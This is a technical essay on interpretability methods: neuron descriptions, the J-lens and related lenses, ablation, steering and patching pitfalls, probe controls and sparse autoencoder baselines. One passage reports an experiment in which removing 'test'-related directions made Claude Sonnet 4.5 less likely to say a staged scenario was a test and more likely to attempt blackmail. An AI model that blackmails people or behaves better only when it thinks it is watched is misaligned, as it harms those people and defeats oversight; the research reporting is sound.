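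The average correlation was 0.15, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance. Bills and colleagues found 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, whose descriptions explained more than half the variance. In its announcement of the study, which has the same title, OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8 and called most of them "not very interesting". *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023) shows that the best-explained neurons were mostly in the first few layers.

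As OpenAI points out, some of the other 98% may represent concepts that nobody has named, so they didn't necessarily all have mixed meanings. Average scores also rose with the capability of the model that wrote the descriptions, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, although theirs scored low too. The figures therefore partly reflect what GPT-4 could do in 2023. A high score doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning either, because a description can list several.

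### What the strongest examples leave out

Describers often see only the passages that activate a component most strongly. Suppose that, out of a million passages, a neuron fires at strength 10 on 100 French contracts, at strength 2 on 900 recipes, and not at all on the rest. The top 20 passages are all French contracts, so any careful reader who saw only those would describe the neuron as a detector of French contracts.

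That description accounts for about 74% of the variance but covers only 10% of the passages in which the neuron fires. Sampling passages from the whole range of activations would immediately reveal the recipes. Bricken and colleagues sampled this way when one of them rated the interpretability of 162 neurons and latents.

Scoring a description on the strongest passages repeats the mistake. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues explain how this affected the GPT-2 XL results of Bills and colleagues, who scored each description on five strongly activating passages and five random ones. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The strongly activating passages all contain "2000", so the description correctly predicts that the neuron fires on them. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001",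 there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the error.

Huang and colleagues therefore deliberately looked for errors. They took 300 neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8, which should be among the best cases. For each description, they asked a language model to list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and to write a sentence containing each one. To find errors in the other direction, they searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired and checked whether the description covered them.

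On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the examples that fitted their description, and the descriptions covered 50% of the examples on which the neurons fired. For instance, a neuron described as responding to "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another, described as responding to four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

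This test is stricter than the original claim. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while a high simulation score was meant to show that a description covered a neuron's strongest activations. Some of the misses may be weak activations that matter little. A neuron's failure to fire on Thursday is harder to dismiss, because the description doesn't mention the exception.

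Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected the model's behaviour as their descriptions implied. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the activation it has for 2000 should make the model answer 2001. In most of their tasks, groups of neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as groups chosen at random. Groups chosen by measuring which neurons fired on the relevant tokens had a much larger effect. The descriptions were therefore a poor guide to which neurons mattered, at least for these tasks. In no task was changing a single neuron enough to produce the expected answer.

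### A different dataset, a different description

Even a careful description of a neuron's strongest examples depends on the text they came from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed this by collecting the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. In about 164,000 questions from Quora, the top sentences suggested that the neuron responded to the meanings of song titles. In about 59,000 sentences from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles. The top sentences from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation.

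The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, so neuron 221 was not a special case.

Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion" and attribute it partly to the fact that each common dataset contains only a small fraction of possible English sentences. A direction that picks out questions about song titles on Quora may pick out something different in a novel. The researchers also attribute the illusion to the geometry of BERT's vectors, where sentences from the same dataset lie close together. A neuron's strongest examples in one dataset may therefore come from a different region than its strongest examples in another.

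When two datasets lead to conflicting descriptions of a neuron, the neuron may have two meanings, or both descriptions may be special cases of a broader pattern that neither dataset shows in full. A researcher who tests only one dataset won't discover the conflict. Writing the description from one dataset and testing it on another is an easy way to check for such a conflict.

### Detection tests and base rates

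Detection results are easy to misread when a component rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000. A reader with a description correctly recognises 95% of the passages in which it fires (the sensitivity) and 95% of those in which it doesn't (the specificity). In 100,000 ordinary passages, the results would be:

| | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader predicts firing | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
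| Reader predicts silence | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

The neuron fires in only 95 of the 5,090 passages where the reader expects it to, a precision of about 1.9%. The same reader, using the same description, would reach 95% precision in a test with equal numbers of firing and silent passages.

The description still has some value, since the neuron fires about 19 times as often in the predicted passages as in ordinary text. A balanced test is also a sensible way to compare two descriptions of the same neuron. But readers can't convert a detection figure, such as the 95% that the company Goodfire reported in 2026, into precision unless they know how often the neurons fire. In the example, even 50% precision would require a specificity of about 99.9%.

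Balanced tests can also give high scores to descriptions that are too broad, a common fault in GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. Suppose a neuron fires only on dogs, which appear in 0.1% of passages, and its description is "animals". Other animals appear in 2% of passages. In a test with 50 dog passages and 50 random silent ones, the description will be wrong about one passage on average, so it scores about 99%. In ordinary text, however, the neuron fires in fewer than 5% of passages that mention an animal.

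Random passages where the component doesn't fire are mostly too easy to expose this. A better test includes near misses, such as passages about cats and horses. Huang and colleagues did this by testing words that fit the description, whether or not the neuron fires on them.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

Most methods produce one description per neuron, which encourages vague summaries when the examples are varied. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of descriptions vary. A language model writes broad descriptions of the passages that strongly activate the neuron, then splits the descriptions into simple conditions. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Finally, the language model rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds, using simulation scores as feedback.

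Liu and colleagues tested the method on three open models. Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B received an average of 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions, depending on the layer, while those in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B received 2.2 to 2.5. Rewriting the descriptions raised the average correlation with real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.52 to 0.62 in one layer of Gemma. This gain is relative to the same method without rewriting, so it shows that feedback helps, but not how much splitting the descriptions helps.

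Each layer's average covers only the 200 neurons that fired most often. Neurons that fire often may well respond to more things than other neurons do, so these averages shouldn't be read as typical of a whole layer.

The number of descriptions a neuron receives isn't a reliable count of its meanings. One Llama neuron received three: the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions or events, and towns anywhere in the world. These describe one idea at different levels of generality. An older method had produced a single description, names of US cities such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. "American college towns" would cover the same examples.

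Another neuron received six descriptions, all about programming code. Two mention the "#" symbol and a third mentions the start of a comment, which Python marks with "#", so the method split one meaning into several. It also lost a candidate for a separate meaning, because one of the first broad descriptions was about words such as "calculate" and "compute", and none of the final six mentions them.

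Lists like these are still useful as hypotheses. If a neuron is listed as responding to "Rolla" and to towns in general, a researcher can test it on Paris and on a village with no university. If it fires on both, the broad description is enough, and if it fires on neither, the college-town description looks better. Splitting helps most when the candidate descriptions make different predictions that researchers can test.

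## Reading what a component writes, and testing it by intervention

A researcher can discover that the "John" neuron does the same thing in the password and Gospel passages only by looking at the vector it adds to the residual stream. The J-lens translates such a vector into a list of words. The researcher then tests whether the words are right by intervening, which means changing the model's activations and recording what happens to its output.

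### From a vector to a list of words

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). They were looking for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it is about to do so.

The calculation starts with a small change to the residual vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at the same and later positions. If the change is small enough, the shift is the change multiplied by a matrix called the Jacobian. Each entry of this matrix is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the earlier vector.

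This matrix differs from text to text, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\; t' \ge t}\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

The average separates what a direction generally leads the model to say from what it leads the model to say in one text. Suppose ten texts each contain a different sum that uses the number nine. In every text, a small push along some direction raises the score of "nine" by 1 and the score of that text's answer by 3. Averaged over the texts, "nine" gains 1 and each answer gains only 0.3, so "nine" comes first. (These numbers are invented.)

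The last step multiplies $J_\ell h$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and sorts the tokens by score. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is one token's J-lens vector, and the token's score is roughly the inner product of that vector with $h$. To read a neuron, a researcher replaces $h$ with the neuron's output vector. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix.

Most of the J-lens's improvement over the logit lens seems to come from counting later tokens. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, versions of the J-lens that count just the next token scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

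Averaging also loses information. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all texts and lowers it in the other half, the effects cancel, and the direction does not show up in the lens even though it affects the score in every text. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) calls the directions that survive averaging coherent modes, and shows that a word's J-lens vector is a mixture of them. A word on the list therefore labels a mixture, which need not match an axis that the model uses.

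*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares the average Jacobian with the best linear prediction of the final vector from the earlier one. It shows that the two are equal if the activations are Gaussian, but they can differ otherwise. For example, the function $f(h) = h^3$ has slope $3h^2$. If $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If $h$ is always either 1 or −1, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1. In Qwen3-8B, the errors from curved functions and non-Gaussian activations were largest in the early layers, which may explain why J-lens readouts there are poor.

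A small share of position pairs also dominates the average. When Yan and colleagues kept only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians, they found the correct intermediate concepts with the lens more often.

Small models may need particular care. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the J-lens ranked correct answers lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested. The replication first averaged over only 30 sequences, but averaging over 150 gave essentially the same result.

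### From a list to a share of variance

The word list ranks tokens but doesn't show how much of the vector they account for. For that, Gurnee and colleagues rebuild the vector as a sum of at most $k$ J-lens vectors:

$$w \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

An algorithm called gradient pursuit chooses the words one at a time. At each step, it finds the J-lens vector that best matches the part of $w$ still unexplained, adds it to the selection, and adjusts the coefficients of all the selected words to reduce the squared error. It stops when it has $k$ words. The weighted sum of the selected vectors is $w$'s J-space component, and the variance explained is the share of $w$'s squared length that this component captures.

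This share depends on a vocabulary of single tokens. "Prompt injection" has to appear as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that the two belong together. A concept without a one-token name may be spread over many words or missing. Gurnee and colleagues have a method for deriving vectors for longer phrases, but they expect it can be improved.

The words also overlap. There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so the same vector has many exact decompositions if $k$ is large enough. Even when $k$ is small, the number of words is hard to interpret. Suppose the unit vectors for "big" and "bigger" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and $w$ lies halfway between them. Either word alone explains 90% of $w$, and both together explain all of it. Someone counting entries would find two concepts, although most people would say there is one.

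When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" in a list, the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Gurnee and colleagues therefore warn that the number of active J-lens vectors is not the number of concepts.

The choice of $k$ is partly arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues usually allow at most 25 words because, in the model's middle layers, adding more than about 25 improves the reconstruction no more than adding random directions would. But they use 16 in one experiment and 25 in another, so the resulting shares aren't directly comparable.

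Finally, the coefficients can't be negative, so $w$ and $-w$ can have very different shares. If $w$ is close to the negative of the "John" vector, "John" explains none of $w$ and nearly all of $-w$. If a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, a researcher has to establish which sign occurs before reading the list.

### The R-lens and the J++ lens

Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens readouts noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model. They couldn't tell whether the lens misses content that the model could put into words or whether those layers contain no such content.

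*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* favours the second explanation. The R-lens calculates the Jacobian differently, using rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for tracing an output back to the parts that contributed to it. It treats the normalisation scale and the curved part of the activation function as constants, and splits the credit for a gated neuron's activation evenly between its two factors.

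The last rule corrects double counting. If the factors are 2 and 3, the activation is their product, 6. Multiplying each factor by the activation's slope with respect to that factor gives 2 × 3 for the first and 3 × 2 for the second, which adds up to 12. The rule instead assigns a contribution of 3 to each factor, so the total matches the activation.

One example prompt asks for the capital of the country where sushi originated. On the token "sushi", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2, while the J-lens doesn't show it until layer 14. An early association between sushi and Japan doesn't prove that the model uses it to find the capital, so the post also reports an ablation test on 30 two-step questions. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction. But on the word-list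 tests, the R-lens showed no benefit in the smallest model of each of the two architectures.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, build on this with the J++ lens. They group the activations in each layer into clusters, calculate a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also uses the R-lens rules and removes spurious tokens from the final list. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate concepts more reliably than either of the other lenses.

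Both new lenses still use a single matrix per layer with one vector per token, so the problems of vocabulary and overlap remain. The same neuron can also have a different share under each lens. The token filter makes the summary easier to read, but it can make a neuron's output look cleaner than it is.

### What the neuron study counted

Shone and Dunlap applied the J-lens to neurons' output vectors. They took a census of "J-share", which is how much of an output vector the lens's words account for. They also audited neurons for unrelated concepts written at the same time, and only this audit bears on concept clarity.

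A high J-share means that a neuron's output is close to a weighted sum of a few word directions. Those words can belong to unrelated concepts, as with the vector that mixed chess and tax law, so someone has to read them and decide whether they belong to one concept at a stated level of generality.

In the audit, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. We can't convert this to a percentage of neurons without knowing how the cases were sampled. Suppose 50 of 1,000 neurons have mixed output vectors, and these 50 fire a tenth as often as the others. They would make up 5% of the neurons but only about 0.5% of a random sample of firings.

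The 1% includes only neurons that add unrelated outputs at once. If a gated neuron's output vector $w$ reads as "John" and the reversed vector $-w$ reads as "Thursday", the neuron has two unrelated outputs but never adds both at once, so it wouldn't count. A neuron that adds one word in response to many unrelated inputs wouldn't count either.

The "John" neuron, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is of this last type and shows why the sign matters. When its gate is open, the second factor in its activation is always negative, so the neuron adds $-w$. Positive activations occur only when the gate is nearly shut, so they are small. The relevant word list is therefore the one for $-w$, which contains "John". A researcher who read the list for $w$ would see the words that the neuron makes less likely.

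I think the audit is good evidence that few neurons write two recognisable concepts in the same vector. This is narrower than Goodfire's claim that most neurons are legible. The audit also relies on the J-lens readout, which could omit a second concept that has no one-token name.

A low J-share is even harder to interpret than a high one. It might mean that the neuron writes something the lens can't name, or that it is in an early layer where the lens works badly. It might also be normal for a vector that stands for one concept, as Gurnee and colleagues' experiments suggest.

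### A small share can have a large effect

Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for single concepts without using the J-lens. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Tell me about" a concept, recorded the residual vector just before the reply, and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space component of 16 words and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6–7% of the vector's variance.

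To find out which part of a representation the model uses when it names a concept, researchers told it to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. At every token position, they replaced either the J-space component or the remainder of the chosen sport's representation with that of another sport. In a second experiment, they swapped a concept that the model needs but never writes. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The concept vectors for these two-step questions came from prompts that imply the same intermediate concept in different ways, and the J-space component of 25 words held about 10–15% of the variance.

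| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

Even the remainder's effect seems to pass through the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values, the swap's success rate fell from 5% to zero in the first experiment and from 28% to 6% in the second.

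In the first experiment, Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change to the same length. Length scales with the square root of variance, so a component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, and the remainder has about 97%. Rescaling therefore strengthened the J-space component roughly four times as much as the remainder. The result shows that a change of a given length has far more effect inside the J-space than outside it, but not that the small component, at its natural size, has more effect than the rest of the vector.

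An ablation experiment comes closer to answering that question because it removes something already present in the activation. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's projection onto the ten strongest J-lens vectors, excluding those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from almost perfect to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage hardly changed. So the J-space matters a great deal for some tasks and very little for others, and we can't tell which from its share of variance.

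A fair objection to the first experiment is that J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on the output, so they are bound to change what the model says. The second experiment is more convincing because replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, even though the model said neither animal's name. If this happened because the "ant" vector contains a little of "6", swapping the animals and swapping the numbers should start to work at the same depth. The animal swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

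The commissioned review found this persuasive evidence against the idea that France and Paris, for example, merely share a general "Frenchness" direction. But in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the intermediate was about as effective as swapping the answer on some of the prompts examined.

#### The least amplified directions

Variance can be a poor guide to importance at the end of a model too. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studied the directions of the final vector that the unembedding amplifies least. A change along these directions barely moves the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities, but the paper reports that they matter disproportionately for predicting the next token.

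The reason not to is that only a few tokens are plausible at any point. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in token $t$'s logit, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the size of the vocabulary. Xu compares the squared distance that the logits move, $D$, with an approximation to the change in the prediction, $F$:

$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2 \qquad\qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'} p_t\, p_{t'}(\delta_t - \delta_{t'})^2$$

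The first sum weights all pairs of tokens equally, while the second gives almost all its weight to pairs of likely tokens. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.5 to "cup" and 0.5 to "glass". If the logit of "cup" rises by 0.1 and that of "glass" falls by 0.1, $D$ is 0.02 and $F$ is 0.005. If the logits of two very unlikely tokens change by the same amounts instead, $D$ is still 0.02, but $F$ is close to zero.

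In ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, Xu replaced the final vector's component in the least amplified 5% of directions with its average. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the prediction several times as much on average. These directions carried a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates. The directions along which the final vectors vary most had a far smaller effect per unit of logit movement.

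The effect varied a lot between documents. The prediction changed more than it did under random changes in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss. Someone who checked only a few documents could easily conclude that these directions are harmless.

Xu's result concerns the last step of a model, while Gurnee and colleagues studied the middle layers. In both places, a reconstruction could leave out a small part of a vector, keep nearly all the variance, and still lose something that affects the model's answer. Researchers can test for this by changing that part and checking whether the answer changes.

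### Ablation, steering and swapping

**Ablation** removes something. Switching off a neuron means setting its activation to zero or to its average. Removing a direction $v$ of length one means subtracting the activation's projection onto it:

$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

If a component stands for one concept and the model relies on that component, ablating it should damage behaviour that involves the concept and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Checking unrelated behaviour tests whether the component stands for only that concept, and requires tasks that fall outside the component's label.

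An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence against a label, because other components may do the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so each could have a sensible label even though the model could get the fact right without that neuron.

**Steering** adds a vector $v$ to the activation $h$, giving $h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the J-lens vector for "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model reported lightning when it had to name the thought, but did not say the word earlier. This suggests that the vector makes the concept available for later use, rather than only making the model more likely to say "lightning"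 next.

**Swapping**, a form of activation patching, replaces one concept with another and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. When the two concepts' directions overlap, the activation's inner product with each one also includes part of the other. For example, if the unit vectors for France and China have a cosine similarity of 0.6, an activation containing 3 units of France and 1 of China has inner products of 3.6 and 2.8 with them. Gurnee and colleagues solve for the underlying amounts, here 3 and 1, and exchange those.

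Swapping one vector for another can test whether the original stands for a concept or just for one answer. If a vector stands for France, replacing it with the vector for China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. If it only promotes "Paris", the swap should change only the answer about the capital. Across countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each kind, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. Countries worked best and number words worst.

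The result can also depend on the task. In a Spanish passage, swapping the vectors for "Spanish" and "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. The swap didn't change the language in which the model continued the passage. A researcher who tested only the continuation would wrongly conclude that the vector is unrelated to Spanish.

A good test of the "John" neuron would be to switch it off in the password passage, the Gospel passage, and other passages where the right answer is "James" or "Luke". If only "John" becomes less likely, the narrow label is right. If all the names become less likely, the neuron probably promotes English first names or biblical names, and the label should be broader. Adding the neuron's output while the model processes neutral text would then show whether it raises the score of "John" outside these passages.

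### When an intervention misleads

The commissioned review points out that an inaccurate direction causes more trouble in an intervention than in a readout. Suppose the model's true direction for a concept is $u$, and the lens gives a direction $v$ whose cosine similarity with $u$ is 0.7. Removing $v$ takes away only $0.7^2$, or 49%, of the concept's strength along $u$. A researcher can subtract more of $v$ to compensate, but that also subtracts more of whatever else $v$ contains. A weak effect may therefore mean that the direction was inaccurate, and a strong effect may come from the other content in $v$.

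An intervention can also affect a model's behaviour by changing the words it writes. Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "testing" from Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone. The model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. It may no longer have recognised the test, but the review suggests that the ablation may only have stopped it from writing certain words, and that their absence from its reasoning affected what it wrote next. The ablation probably had some further effect, according to the review, because the unmodified model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

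#### The subspace patching illusion

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda describe how a patch along a direction can change a model's output in exactly the expected way even though the model doesn't use that direction to carry the concept.

In the simplest case, an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. The second affects the output directly, but it is always 0 on real inputs. Now take an input without the concept, $(-1, 0)$, and copy in part of the activation from an input with it, $(1, 0)$:

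| What the researcher copies | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal direction between them | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two inputs differ by $(2, 0)$, which projects onto the diagonal as $(1, 1)$, so the patch adds 1 to both coordinates. This turns a difference that has no effect on the output into a signal that never occurs naturally and does change the output. A search for the direction with the largest effect would find the diagonal or a direction near it, and a researcher might report that the model stores the concept there.

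The table also suggests that if copying part of an activation has a large effect and copying all of it has none, the partial result needs another explanation. This check is imperfect because a real effect can also disappear when another part of the activation cancels it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that the formal definition of an illusion also covers explanations that people would find intuitive and want to accept, and that the illusions found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The reply weakens the claim that such results are always illusory. But the arithmetic in the table still holds, so a successful patch on its own doesn't establish that a direction carries a concept.

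J-lens vectors partly avoid this problem because each one is an average gradient. If later layers completely ignore a coordinate, the gradient along it is zero, so the vector has no component there. In the table's example, the J-lens vector would lie along the second coordinate alone, and a swap would change nothing because that coordinate is the same in both inputs. This protection depends on how accurate the linear approximation is, and it doesn't extend to directions that researchers find by searching for a large effect.

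Steering vectors found by such a search can be just as misleading. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt set out to produce these vectors, so they aren't evidence that a typical neuron's output behaves this way, but they show that success at one strength can't establish what a vector means. A claim that a neuron writes one concept should hold across the range of activations the neuron actually reaches, and when combined with the other vectors the model normally adds at the same time.

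## Controls: known answers, random baselines and repeated runs

A component can score well on an interpretability test for reasons unrelated to its meaning. To judge a score, a researcher needs the scores the same test gives when the right answer is known, or when there is nothing to find.

Researchers who used probes met this problem before SAEs became popular. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. If it predicts well, the vectors may encode parts of speech, or the probe may simply have memorised the usual tag for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separated these possibilities with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to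 predict it. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. The results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

| Probe | Accuracy on real tags | Accuracy on random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more powerful probe is very slightly more accurate, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it does almost as well on meaningless tags. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on meaningless ones its selectivity. Measuring selectivity also changed their comparison of ELMo's layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). It may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes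 it easier to tell which word is present.

Control tasks have a limitation, because vectors that identify words clearly also help a probe predict random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection, arguing that accuracy on a control task depends on the vectors as well as the probe.

A control also has to account for simpler cues that a probe could rely on. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from earlier positions work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control.

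### Data with known features

The most direct control for SAEs is artificial data whose features the researcher has chosen. Using such data, Korznikov and colleagues found SAEs that explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. Each artificial activation had 100 dimensions and was a weighted sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200 random directions. In the more realistic of two versions of the data, the most common features could occur about 20,000 times as often as the rarest. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so it could have represented the true solution.

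The recovery score for a true feature $f_i$ is its cosine similarity with the closest of the SAE's directions $d_j$:

$$\text{recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

Even this score needs a random baseline. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.35 with any given feature, so a score of 0.4 would mean very little, while a score above 0.8 would almost never arise by chance.

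The uneven frequencies of the features explain part of the gap between variance explained and feature recovery. With the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activations. An SAE can explain a lot of variance by learning these features and approximating the rest.

But frequency can't be the whole explanation. In the other version of the data, all features were equally common, and three of the four SAE designs still explained about 67% of the variance while recovering almost none of the features. One of the three, BatchTopK, had latents matching only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. With so many directions in only 100 dimensions, an SAE can combine 20 wrong ones and still come close to the vector it is reconstructing.

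TopK was the exception. It recovered 99.9% of the features when they were equally common and 43% when they weren't. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, whereas BatchTopK, for example, limits only the average over a batch. TopK also came closest to the true features on SynthSAEBench, a public set of artificial data with correlated features. With 20 active latents, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31–0.44 for the other designs. So SAEs don't inherently fail to recover features, at least on data that really is a sum of fixed directions.

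Researchers can also use artificial data to test the benchmarks themselves. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and checked whether those closer to the true features scored higher on common benchmarks. Sparse probing, which measures how well a few latents can detect a concept, did reasonably well. With four latents and features that the SAEs had room to learn, the rank correlation between its scores and the SAEs' match to the true features was 0.76.

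The spurious correlation removal benchmark did badly. It measures whether switching off some latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue. With 500 latents switched off, the correlation between benchmark score and SAE quality was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse. With the usual ten switched off, a perfect SAE built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

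### SAEs with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds that could learn only in part:

- The Frozen Decoder gives each latent a random direction and never changes it. Training can adjust only when each latent fires and how strongly.
- The Frozen Encoder uses fixed random weights to decide what each latent responds to. Training can adjust the firing thresholds and the directions.
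- The Soft-Frozen Decoder also starts from random directions but lets them move a little. Each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

If a test detects learned features, an ordinary SAE should easily beat all three. The table shows averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single most relevant latent. Editing is the score on RAVEL, which tests whether changing latents can, for instance, change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer for which language Parisians speak.

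| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen Decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The best baseline scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, a detection test run by a language model, and the trained SAE scored 0.90. In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues report these scores alongside those for probing (0.69 for a baseline, 0.72 for the trained SAE) and editing (0.73 for a baseline, 0.72 for the trained SAE). The probing and editing scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on both tests. Still, an SAE can clearly score well on one of these tests while large parts of it stay random or nearly random.

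The meaning of a tie depends on which part of the SAE the test uses. Chanin took a released SAE for the same layer of Gemma and shuffled its decoder, so that every latent fired as before but was paired with another latent's output direction. He also built an SAE with entirely random weights and set its threshold so that about as many latents were active as in the released SAE.

| Test | Released SAE | Shuffled decoder | Entirely random |
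|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing (RAVEL) | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling made no difference to probing or interpretability, because both depend only on when latents fire. A Frozen Decoder SAE can therefore do well on them if its trained encoder has learned something useful. The Frozen Encoder is the more relevant control for these two tests, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

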